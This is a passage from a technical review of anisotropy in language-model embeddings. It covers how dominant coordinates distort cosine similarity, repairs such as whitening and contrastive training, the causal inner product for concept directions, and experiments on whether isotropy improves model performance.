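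The similarity ranking can change if the large coordinate varies. If it is 30 for x and z but 5 for y, the cosine is 0.90 between x and y and 0.98 between x and z, so z, the sentence with the opposite meaning, ranks first. Subtracting the coordinate's average doesn't fix this, because the coordinate still varies much more than the other two.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for both effects in the transformers GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They split the average cosine of 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia text into contributions from each of the 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for about 99% of the average. In the static word vectors word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate accounted for more than 11%.

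They then removed the largest contributors and measured how well the new cosines explained the variation in the old ones. After they removed one coordinate, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in XLNet's last layer and 5% in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer they explained 82% after the removal of one coordinate and 23% after the removal of three. (The results for removing five coordinates match those for three to the third decimal in all 12 transformer layers listed, which is probably a copying error.)

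The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity may have little effect on the model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The large values often occurred at full stops or the first position in the text, which fits the account of massive activations in the previous section.

### Agreement with human judgements

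To find out whether the other coordinates held useful information, Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 sentences and tried four treatments:

- **Standardising** subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It worked best, and improved agreement with the ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers.
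- **Subtracting the mean** helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a great deal.
- **Removing the mean and the top seven principal components** generally helped, but agreement stayed poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.
- **Replacing each coordinate by its rank within the vector** helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

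The second result separates the two problems well. Centring removed the common direction, yet a few coordinates still determined which pairs scored highest.

After standardising, the last layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning, but these results suggest that the layers keep this information and that raw cosine does not reflect it.

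Standardising works because these models concentrate the large variance in single coordinates. As an earlier example showed, it does not weaken a dominant direction that mixes all the coordinates equally.

### Nineteen encoders and nineteen measures

The broadest evidence on when cosine similarity fails comes from Parupudi, who tested 19 text encoders (models that turn a text into one vector) on seven datasets. Ten had contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts a high cosine. The other nine, including BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, were language models without this training. The datasets covered graded similarity, paraphrase detection and whether one sentence follows from another.

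For each encoder and dataset, Parupudi scored the sentence pairs with 19 similarity measures that have no parameters to fit, and evaluated each measure by the rank correlation between its scores and the dataset's labels.

In nine of the 19 encoders, the coordinate with the largest variance accounts for more than 1% of the total variance. On these nine, the best alternative to cosine beat it by 0.055 on average, and by a clear margin in 87% of the encoder–dataset combinations. On the other ten, the average gain was 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero.

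Picking the best alternative separately for each combination could exaggerate the gain. It made little difference here, because one measure gained 0.053 on its own. These are the average gains over cosine for eight of the measures:

| Measure | Treatment of a very large coordinate | Nine concentrated encoders | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two vectors | Counts only as the highest or lowest rank | +0.053 | 0.000 |
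| Canberra | Contributes at most 1, like any other coordinate | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Bray–Curtis | Adds absolute differences, then divides by overall size | +0.039 | −0.001 |
| Fractional distance | Adds square roots of differences | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| Manhattan | Adds absolute differences | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean | Adds squared differences | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Chebyshev | Uses only the largest difference | −0.115 | −0.042 |
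| Dot product | Adds products without dividing by the lengths | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The fractional, Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev distances belong to one family and differ only in how much weight they give to large differences. On the concentrated encoders, the results get steadily worse as that weight increases, which is good evidence that large coordinates spoil the comparison.

GPT-2 is the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random pairs. The best alternative to cosine gains 0.148 on this model. Parupudi represented each sentence by the average of GPT-2's token vectors. If the large value in that coordinate comes mainly from the first token, its average shrinks as the sentence gets longer, so cosine may partly measure how similar the sentences are in length.

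Switching from cosine to another similarity measure doesn't make a plain language model a good encoder. Cosine's average correlation is 0.324 on the concentrated encoders and 0.602 on the rest, so the 0.055 gain from switching closes only about a fifth of the gap.

### What predicts the gain?

The largest coordinate's share of the variance predicts the gain well. Over all 19 encoders, the linear correlation between the two is 0.95 (0.91 without GPT-2), and the rank correlation is 0.86. The first principal component's share has a linear correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

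Parupudi also ruled out several other explanations. Qwen2.5-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral both have about 7 billion parameters, but their gains are 0.067 and 0.004, so size alone does not explain the difference. Scaling every vector to length 1 hardly changes the average gain. The variance share also predicts the gain among encoders for which cosine works equally well.

The evidence that geometry matters rather than training is more limited. It comes from two encoders: E5-Mistral, whose embeddings are concentrated despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT, whose embeddings are well spread without it.

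IsoScore has a linear correlation of only about 0.55 with the gain, partly because most of its range covers encoders that gain almost nothing. It runs from 0.028 to 0.393 among these ten well-spread encoders, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 among the nine concentrated ones. A straight line fits poorly because the gain is nearly flat over the first range and changes steeply over the second. IsoScore does better when the encoders are compared by rank, which is less affected by this compression.

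The other reason is that IsoScore divides by the number of dimensions. Whether one direction dominates a cosine depends on its share of the variance, not on how many nearly empty dimensions the space has. RoBERTa and SFR-Embedding-Mistral have nearly the same score, 0.029 and 0.028, but gains of 0.057 and 0.004. The score corresponds to a participation ratio (PR) of about 23 in RoBERTa's 768 dimensions and about 116 in SFR's 4,096. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B both score 0.002, although their PRs are roughly 2.5 and 8.

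The average random cosine also predicts the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. E5-large has a higher average random cosine than Qwen2.5-7B (0.70 versus 0.57), yet no alternative noticeably improves its results. Its vectors share a strong direction, but variation along that direction doesn't dominate the ranking.

A high baseline affects any fixed cut-off, such as treating every pair above 0.8 as a match. Fitting one order-preserving curve from scores to labels fixes this. In Parupudi's tests, such a curve reduced the differences in squared error between measures by a factor of 20.

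### Removing the dominant directions

To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed them and scored everything again. On the nine concentrated encoders, the results were:

| Directions removed | Reduction in the alternatives' gain | Average correlation for cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.324 |
| Top 1 | 38% | 0.364 |
| Top 5 | 76% | – |
| Top 10 | 87% | 0.417 |
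| 10 random directions | 10% | – |

The random control shows that deleting ten arbitrary directions has little effect. Targeted removal raised cosine's average by 0.093, more than the 0.055 gained by switching to the best alternative measure.

The dominant directions can contain useful information as well as interference, so the test doesn't isolate variance perfectly. On the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014 on average.

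### What the repairs do, and what they lose

**Removing top components** is the treatment that Mu and Viswanath used on static word vectors. For a centred vector v and leading principal components u1 to uk, it computes

repaired vector = v − (u1 · v)u1 − … − (uk · v)uk

Their rule of thumb is to remove about one component per hundred dimensions. This deletes whatever those components contain, so it suits spaces where a few directions dominate for reasons unrelated to meaning. The right number varies. In RoBERTa's last layer, for example, Timkey and van Schijndel got better agreement with human ratings by removing one component than by removing seven.

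**Whitening** keeps every direction but makes all the variances equal. It centres the vectors, rotates them onto their principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the variances are 100, 1 and 0.01, whitening multiplies the three coordinates by 0.1, 1 and 10. The covariance matrix becomes the identity and IsoScore becomes 1, whether or not the vectors are more useful.

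Whitening is reversible if every variance is above zero, because it divides by known numbers. But it removes the differences in size between directions, which is harmful when large directions carry meaning and small ones carry noise. A small sample makes this worse, because some of its variances are close to zero by chance, and whitening greatly magnifies those directions.

**Normalising flows** replace the linear map with a learned, reversible, non-linear one. Parupudi cites BERT-flow, a 2020 method that maps BERT's sentence vectors to a more even distribution. Training chooses the map f so that the transformed vectors are likely under a standard Gaussian, with a correction for how much f stretches or squeezes the space:

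log density of v = log Gaussian density of f(v) + log |determinant of f's derivative at v|

Unlike whitening, a flow can straighten curves and fill the gaps between clusters. But a gap may represent a real distinction, such as a difference in topic, and closing it can bring unrelated texts close together, even though the original vectors can still be recovered.

**Contrastive training** changes the encoder itself. For a text x, a related text y⁺ and unrelated texts y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and so on, it minimises

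−log [exp(s(x, y⁺)) / (exp(s(x, y⁺)) + sum over k of exp(s(x, yₖ⁻)))]

where s is a similarity score, typically the cosine divided by a constant. The numerator pulls related texts together, and the other terms in the denominator push unrelated texts apart. Unlike whitening, this uses evidence about which texts belong together. It therefore has no reason to preserve distinctions that the training pairs don't reward.

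Contrastive training can greatly reduce a general-purpose model's ability on other tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B this way, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 55.80% to 9.86%, though its score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 64.96% to 62.68%. Keeping a separate copy of the model for embeddings avoids this loss. Chen and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to prefer good paraphrases, kept the maths score at 52.01%.

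Contrastive training doesn't guarantee an isotropic space either. In Parupudi's sample, most contrastively trained encoders have IsoScores above 0.11, but E5-Mistral's is 0.008.

### Search with misspelled queries

A dense retriever is a search system that represents queries and documents as vectors and returns the documents most similar to the query. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the geometry of these vectors predicts how badly search deteriorates when a query changes slightly. It compares seven retrievers on three collections of documents.

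Retrievers with a high average random cosine lost more accuracy when queries contained spelling mistakes or synonyms. The correlations between the average cosine and the loss were:

| Change to the query | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

IsoScore had no consistent relationship with any of the five kinds of change to the query. Its correlations with vulnerability to planted documents were 0.65, 0.14 and 0.62, so if anything the more isotropic retrievers were easier to attack, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

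With only seven retrievers, any of these correlations could reflect some other difference between the models. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model with a penalty on the cosine between documents. On one collection, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139. Search accuracy stayed at 35.5, and robustness didn't consistently improve.

We would expect this of a common direction because a vector shared by all the documents shifts all their scores equally, as with the rows of an unembedding matrix, and so doesn't affect their order. A high average cosine can therefore indicate that a retriever is weak without causing the weakness.

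### Concept directions and the shared mean

Similar problems arise when researchers find a direction for a concept by averaging the hidden states of texts that express it. If the hidden states share a mean m, the averages for two concepts are m + a and m + b, where a and b are the parts specific to each concept. If m has length 10, a and b have length 1, and all three are perpendicular, the cosine between the averages is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the two concepts have nothing in common.

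In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the hidden states of fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in layer 29 of GPT-2 XL and compared the average for each genre with the rows of the unembedding matrix. The five closest tokens were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean for general text, the closest tokens included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

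The mean also matters for steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output. In the example above, 99% of the squared length of m + a comes from m, so adding m + a moves the hidden state mostly along the common direction and only slightly towards the concept. A later paper, *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), gives the same reason for centring.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested centring on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. They averaged GPT-J's hidden states over examples of each task and added the result to new prompts that had no examples. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the improvement came from the capital and translation tasks, and centring didn't help at every layer. Its benefit also didn't seem to follow the differences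 in anisotropy between layers, so the size of the shared mean can't be the whole explanation.

Many steering vectors need no centring, because researchers compute them as the average vector for texts with a property minus the average vector for texts without it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that this subtraction cancels the shared mean.

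Uneven variance doesn't cancel, and it makes the cosines between unrelated vectors larger. In a centred cloud, the typical size of such a cosine is about 1/√PR, because of the link between PR and squared dot products. This is 0.04 for an isotropic cloud in 768 dimensions, but 0.63 for a cloud with a PR of 2.5. A cosine of 0.5 between two concept directions would therefore be strikingly high in the first space but unremarkable in the second.

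### The causal inner product

Centring and whitening reduce anisotropy, but they don't explain why ordinary angles inside a model should mean anything. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training alone doesn't give these angles a meaning.

A model's score for a token is λ · γ, where λ is the final hidden state and γ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every γ and halve the first coordinate of every λ. The scores don't change, so neither do the model's predictions. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the unembedding space become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6. Any other invertible linear map of γ also preserves the scores, as long as a compensating map is applied to λ.

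A page on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes interpretability research, makes a similar point about hidden states in earlier layers. It adds that the extreme values in a few coordinates suggest that something in the model or its training favours particular axes. So although the coordinates can be changed in the way Park and colleagues describe without affecting the predictions, training may still favour some coordinates over others.

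To choose a meaningful geometry, Park and colleagues require the directions for causally separable concepts to be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as with language (English or French) and gender (male or female).

They also assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From these two conditions they derive a family of possible inner products, and they use the simplest member:

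causal inner product of u and v = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

The causal inner product of two vectors x and y is xᵀC⁻¹y, where C is the covariance matrix of the rows of the unembedding matrix. This is the ordinary dot product after applying the transformation that whitens those rows. If C is diagonal with variances 4 and 1, the causal inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so it undoes the arbitrary doubling of the first coordinate.

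The choice of inner product isn't unique. In a space with n dimensions, n numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting them. The formula applies to the unembedding matrix, which is the same for every input. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this matrix with hidden states, which change with the text, and proposes a different inner product for them.

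Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical changes, word relations and pairs of languages. They estimated each concept's direction from pairs such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but related concepts, such as those about verbs, formed visible groups.

The formula also converts a direction γ in the unembedding space into a steering vector, C⁻¹γ. Adding the male-to-female vector to the hidden state for "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king". As the theory predicts, it didn't change the preference for "king" over the capitalised "King".

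### Tests and criticism

Later studies offer some support. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examined 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models and found them largely separable under the causal inner product. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a method for extracting interpretable features from the unembedding matrix produced meaningful features only after whitening.

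The main criticism is that near-perpendicular directions are easy to find. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* likewise says the evidence weakened once researchers observed that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular.

Whitening makes this objection stronger. It raises the PR of the unembedding rows to n, so the typical cosine between unrelated directions falls to 1/√n, which is 0.016 in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. We would then expect small cosines between separable concepts by chance. The groups of related concepts and the steering results are better evidence, because chance wouldn't produce them.

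The same problem affects a later claim about hierarchies. If "mammal" is a kind of "animal", the step from the animal vector to the mammal vector should be perpendicular to the animal vector, giving a cosine of 0. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested this on 120 pairs of mathematical concepts in two models, using whitened hidden states, and found cosines between −0.67 and −0.68. Replacing the parent with an unrelated concept gave −0.70.

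If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a − b and b is −0.71, because the step from b to a points partly away from b. If the concept vectors are also equally long, the reported values imply a cosine of about 0.1 between a concept and its parent and 0.02 between unrelated concepts. The vectors for a concept and its parent were therefore almost as unrelated as those for two random concepts.

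In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the specific directions in C matter. They aligned the vectors of two languages after whitening, then repeated this with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances along random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the fake one in 51.0%.

Both results are close to chance, so there was hardly any benefit to attribute to the real directions. The whitening may also have been too weak, because Acharya and colleagues added 0.1 to every variance to stabilise it. If the rows were in their original units, this would obscure most of the real differences between the variances. The rows of Llama-3.2-1B have an estimated length of about 1, so the variances in its 2,048 dimensions average only about 0.0005.

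Their other main finding fits the causal inner product better. Concept directions estimated from hidden states lay mostly in the low-variance directions of the unembedding matrix. Random directions showed much of the same effect, but it was stronger for concept directions in 13 of the 17 models. Differences between rows of the unembedding matrix, such as "queen" minus "king", instead lay mostly in its high-variance directions.

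The formula C⁻¹γ predicts a shift of this kind because it divides each component by its variance. If γ has components of 1 along directions with variances 4 and 1, the matching direction for hidden states has components 0.25 and 1. A stronger test would check whether real concept directions shrink by the predicted amounts.

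## Does making a model more isotropic improve it?

Evening out the variance across directions can make cosine comparisons more useful, but a language model predicts the next token with a trained output layer, not cosine similarity. That layer can give each direction as much weight as it needs. In most experiments, raising isotropy in such models didn't improve them, and in some it made them worse. One proposed explanation is that a model has to sort its inputs into clusters, which makes its embeddings anisotropic.

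### Clusters against isotropy

Two classes of points in the plane, such as positive and negative film reviews, might each have variance 1 in every direction, with means at (a, 0) and (−a, 0). The gap between the means adds a² to the horizontal variance, so the combined points have variance 1 + a² horizontally and 1 vertically. As the classes move apart, the IsoScore falls from 1 at a = 0 to 0.80 at a = 1, 0.20 at a = 3 and 0.02 at a = 10.

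Mickus and Attieh argue that the conflict is general. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, let c be the average distance to other points with the same label, and s the average distance to the nearest group with a different label. Then

silhouette = (s − c) / max(s, c)

A value near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. A high score therefore requires points with the same label to be close together. They argue that isotropy requires large distances between all pairs of points, including pairs that share a label, so both goals can be met only if no two points have the same label. They extend the argument to linear classifiers, which score each class by a dot product with a class vector. They say the ideal arrangement for such a classifier collapses each class to a single point.

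IsoScore rises with the cosine of the angle between the variance vector and the all-ones vector. This cosine is S/(√n Q), where S is the total variance and Q is the length of the variance vector. In their step about isotropy, Mickus and Attieh keep only S and acknowledge that they ignore the denominator. But S only measures the size of the cloud, which doesn't affect IsoScore.

With the denominator restored, clusters and isotropy can coexist if there are enough classes. Three equally large classes, each collapsed to one corner of an equilateral triangle, have a silhouette score of 1 and an IsoScore of 1. In general, k collapsed classes vary in at most k − 1 directions, so

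IsoScore ≤ (k − 2)/(n − 1)

In 768 dimensions the limit is 0 for two classes and 0.003 for four, but 769 classes of equal size can reach 1. In gpt-oss-120b, the classes are 201,088 tokens and the final hidden states have 2,880 dimensions, so the number of classes doesn't force those states to be anisotropic, though unequal class sizes still might. If one corner of the triangle has 98% of the points and the others have 1% each, the IsoScore drops to 0.61.

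A linear classifier doesn't need collapsed classes either. In the two-class example with a = 3, if each class has a vertical variance of 10 instead of 1, the whole cloud has variance 10 in both directions and an IsoScore of 1. If the classes are Gaussian, the sign of the horizontal coordinate still identifies the class of 99.9% of the points, and the silhouette score is about 0.5. Adding 766 more directions with variance 10 brings the silhouette score close to 0 but doesn't affect the classifier or the IsoScore. So with few classes in many dimensions, accurate linear classification is possible in an isotropic space even though tight clusters are not.

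Training may still favour anisotropy, because the loss keeps falling as the classes move further apart, even after the classifier labels every point correctly. Mickus and Attieh tested this by training sentence and word vectors directly, along with a linear classifier, for 1,000 steps. On all four tasks, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98 during training. Results were similar for three sentence encoders on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests.

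Some of this result is automatic. With two labels, the gradient for every vector is a multiple of the difference between the two class vectors, so training pushes all the points along one line, and the variance grows mostly along that line. The experiment also used no held-out data. Mickus and Attieh note that encouraging isotropy could still help on new data by keeping the vectors from getting too tied to one set of labels.

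*Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning* adds an isotropy penalty to image classifiers trained on several datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When a model learned all the classes together, the penalty hardly changed accuracy or isotropy. The paper attributes this to the features already being highly isotropic, which fits the exception for many balanced classes. When the classes arrived in stages, the penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

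### Changing isotropy during fine-tuning

Rudman and Eickhoff tested the effect on language models by adding isotropy to the training loss. Their method, I-STAR, minimises

loss = cross-entropy + λ(1 − IsoScore\*)

where IsoScore\* is the version of the score for small batches. A positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative λ discourages it. They compared I-STAR with the older cosine penalty, applied to the M hidden states h1 to hM that a batch produces in the last layer:

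loss = cross-entropy + (λ/M²) × sum over all i ≠ j of cos(hi, hj)

They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on nine tasks. The tasks included judging sentiment, grammar and similarity, recognising paraphrases and answering questions. Each reported score is an average over five random seeds. These are the changes relative to ordinary fine-tuning, in points on each task's 100-point scale, with F1 as the score for question answering:

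| Model | I-STAR: tasks better / worse | Average change | Cosine penalty: tasks better / worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6 / 2 (one tie) | +0.50 | 2 / 7 | −1.33 |
| BERT | 8 / 1 | +0.31 | 3 / 6 | −0.44 |
| DistilBERT | 7 / 2 | +0.25 | 2 / 7 | −0.31 |

All the I-STAR results come from negative values of λ, which make the hidden states less isotropic. One of the clearer gains was on SQuAD, a question-answering test, where BERT's F1 rose from 87.02 to 87.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between seeds. But DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 87.40 to 86.25 on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

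The direction of the effect is better established than the gain. Rudman and Eickhoff tried three negative and three positive values of λ, and a negative value was best in all 27 combinations of model and task. That would be extremely unlikely if the sign made no difference. Discouraging isotropy therefore seems better than encouraging it, at least in this setting.

It is less certain that discouraging isotropy is better than leaving it alone. I-STAR was tuned over 24 settings of λ and the blending weight for each model and task, while ordinary fine-tuning had neither parameter to tune. If the reported scores came from the same runs used to choose the settings, they would be inflated. With typical variation between seeds, picking the best of 24 equally good settings would add about a quarter of a point, and the average gain over all 27 combinations of model and task is only 0.35 points. Rudman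 and Eickhoff's conclusion that anisotropy is "essential" for performance is much stronger than these gains support.

The comparison with the cosine penalty provides little evidence about isotropy. The penalty moved the mean of the hidden states, mainly in one coordinate, but the last layers still had IsoScore\* values of only 0.004 to 0.007 after fine-tuning on a sentiment task. The losses in the table are therefore evidence about the common direction, or about the disruption that any extra penalty can cause. Rudman and Eickhoff also fixed the cosine penalty's λ at 1 but tuned I-STAR.

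An unstable isotropy penalty can lower performance by more than the reported gains raise it. On RTE, a small test of logical inference, training without the larger sample that stabilises IsoScore\* lowered performance by 3.9% for ALBERT, 6.2% for BERT and 0.8% for DistilBERT, compared with the best blending weight. Earlier penalties computed from small batches may have hurt performance for the same reason.

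Rudman and Eickhoff cite the clustering argument to explain why isotropy hurts, but it can't explain everything they found. The relationship between lower isotropy and better performance was among the strongest on STS-B, where the model predicts a graded similarity score and there are no classes to separate. They also cite a 2018 paper by Zhu and colleagues on how anisotropy helps networks escape poor solutions, but that paper is about the noise in weight updates, not the hidden states.

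In Rudman and Eickhoff's measurements, encouraging isotropy mainly changed the early layers, and the later ones stayed highly anisotropic. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model with isotropic later layers would perform. They also point out that fine-tuning gives a model few steps to reorganise vectors that were anisotropic from the start, so a model trained from scratch with the isotropy penalty might behave differently.

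### More pretraining, translation and summaries

Meyer and Buys used both penalties in further pretraining on African languages, rather than in fine-tuning, and then tested the nine models on inference, general knowledge and maths. With I-STAR set to encourage isotropy, every model's average score was within 0.2 points of its score after the same training without a penalty.

I-STAR did change the geometry. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the final layer's IsoScore by 0.027, which in 4,096 dimensions corresponds to an increase of about 110 in the participation ratio. The average score fell from 25.0 to 24.8. Negative values of λ, which had worked best for Rudman and Eickhoff, did not help in the preliminary tests.

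The cosine penalty changed the average score by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. It did slightly better than I-STAR in the larger models, so Meyer and Buys conclude that keeping individual vectors distinct matters more than using the whole space evenly. But the penalty's gains over ordinary training in those models were all 0.1 points, apart from 0.4 points for Gemma 3 4B, which is too little to support the conclusion. The simpler reading is that neither property of the final layer made much difference.

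The strongest evidence of harm comes from *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues tested the cosine penalty, normalising flows and spectrum control, which pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly declining target:

penalty = λ × sum over k of (σk − target k)²

On GLUE, only two of 100 comparisons between models with and without one of these methods showed a statistically significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce. In translation, spectrum control raised one of the isotropy scores from just under 0.9 to 1.00 but lowered the BLEU score from 26.15 to 22.94 for English to Romanian and from 22.81 to 16.27 for German to English. It also slightly lowered a model's scores for summarising news articles. The cosine penalty changed neither isotropy nor translation quality significantly.

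Ding and colleagues describe this as a negative relationship between isotropy and performance. But nearly all the variation in isotropy comes from spectrum control, whose penalty depends on the absolute size of the singular values as well as their ratios, so a matrix with equal singular values would still be penalized if they were too large or too small. On some GLUE tasks, spectrum control stopped the model from learning, and it gave the same answer to every question. These results are a good reason not to use spectrum control, but they don't separate the effect of isotropy from the effect of forcing a trained matrix to a preset scale.

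### A drop in isotropy as answers form

*Isotropy Cliffs* connects the sharp drop in IsoScore in the middle-to-late layers with how a model arrives at an answer. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state of each prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the answer letter.

IsoScore rose from about 0.004 in the early layers to a peak of only about 0.012 before the drop. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, these scores correspond to participation ratios of about 17 and 50. The drop came as the hidden states for questions with the same answer letter moved closer together. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the silhouette score in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.02 to 0.27 between layers 23 and 24. Reading the answer directly from the hidden state gave 33% accuracy before the drop and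 96% after it.

As in any clustered data, the separation between the four answer groups adds variance in only a few directions. In Qwen3-8B, the share of variance in the top ten components rose from 38% to 63%.

Models with steeper drops in IsoScore were usually more accurate. Coskun and colleagues tested each model on four sets of questions, with four prompt layouts and zero, two or four worked examples. Across all the models, the change in log IsoScore had a Spearman correlation of −0.84 with accuracy. Within single models, the correlation ranged from −0.78 to −0.92.

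Much of that correlation may come from the difference between easy and hard questions. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was mostly high and IsoScore dropped steeply. On MMLU-Pro, a much harder set, accuracy never exceeded 51.5% and IsoScore usually rose slightly at the same layers. Among the Qwen3-8B results on ARC-Easy, the steepest drop (−0.73) and the shallowest (−0.37) both came with 93.4% accuracy.

A model can also answer well without the drop in IsoScore. With one prompt layout and no worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B answered 85.3% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly even though its log IsoScore rose by 0.09. Qwen3-8B's IsoScore also rose, and it got about half of the MMLU-Pro questions right, far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven options. The drop might have happened in other layers in these cases, since Coskun and colleagues picked only one pair of layers per model, by inspecting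 the profiles.

### Isotropy or the answer itself?

To test whether the drop matters causally, Coskun and colleagues removed the top ten principal components at different layers, which raises IsoScore. They estimated the components from 4,000 questions in OpenBookQA, another science test, and measured accuracy on about 1,000 others:

| Model | No removal | Removed just before the drop | Removed just after the drop |
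|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% |

They conclude that preventing the drop in isotropy harms the model, but removing the top components also deletes information. Just after the drop, differences between the answer groups account for much of the variance, so the top components probably contain the answer. The paper's own measurements support this, since reading the answer directly from that layer after the removal gave 26–30% accuracy, close to guessing among four options.

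The removals just before the drop also suggest that high-variance directions are fairly dispensable until they encode the answer. The top ten components already held 33–57% of the variance there, and deleting them lowered performance by 0.4 to 7.1 points.

The appendix has no control that separates the two explanations. Its only comparisons are with the other layers and with adding the ten components instead of removing them, which lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Removing ten random directions would be a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions they would contain about 0.2% of the variance on average, so removing them would barely change the answer or IsoScore.

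A better control would delete equally large directions that don't distinguish the answer letters. If accuracy stayed high while IsoScore rose, isotropy itself would not be the problem. One could also shrink the top components without deleting them and check whether later layers can still use the answer.

After the removal, Qwen3-8B's answer clusters formed again around layer 28, about five layers later than usual, and its final accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. The rest of its hidden states must have contained enough information to work out the answer again. So, at least in this model, an isotropy drop at that layer isn't necessary for a correct answer.

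### Forecasting time series

Evidence from forecasting appears to favour isotropy. In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting* (2025), Shelim, Xu and colleagues tested five transformers that predict numerical series such as electricity demand, rainfall and car sales. They report that stronger isotropy goes with lower forecasting error across 12 real and 10 artificial data sets.

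They measure the average cosine similarity within clusters after centring each one, and count values near 0 as isotropic. But centring alone brings this average close to 0 for most clusters, whatever their shape.

These models are highly anisotropic by the covariance definition. In all 12 layers of Chronos-Bolt, a single principal component covers at least 80% of the variance on the example data set, so each layer's participation ratio is below 1.6. In the other four models, it takes between one and four components to reach 80%. The models still forecast well, which Shelim and colleagues find surprising. The models' performance is evidence that good forecasts don't require high isotropy.

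Their measure is also only loosely related to the error. On one seasonal data set, shortening the input to Chronos-T5 from 500 time steps to 100 raised the error from 0.0000066 to 0.079, but the average cosine only rose from 0.0008 to 0.0011. On a linear data set, the same model had a cosine of 0.25, which counts as weak isotropy, but an error of only 0.000025. Noise and short inputs make a series harder to forecast and could also change the geometry, so even a close relationship wouldn't show that isotropy improves the forecast.

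### Which tasks favour which geometry

Whether isotropy helps depends on how a task uses the vectors. Suppose texts on two topics lie at −10 and +10 along one axis, with variance 1 around those points in each of 768 directions. The average squared distance is 1,536 between texts on the same topic and 1,936 between texts on different topics, so a clustering method based on distance can find the two groups. Whitening divides the coordinates on that axis by about 10. The averages become 1,534 and 1,538, so the groups are nearly impossible to find by distance. A linear classifier trained on the whitened vectors can still separate the topics perfectly, because it can give the first axis a larger weight.

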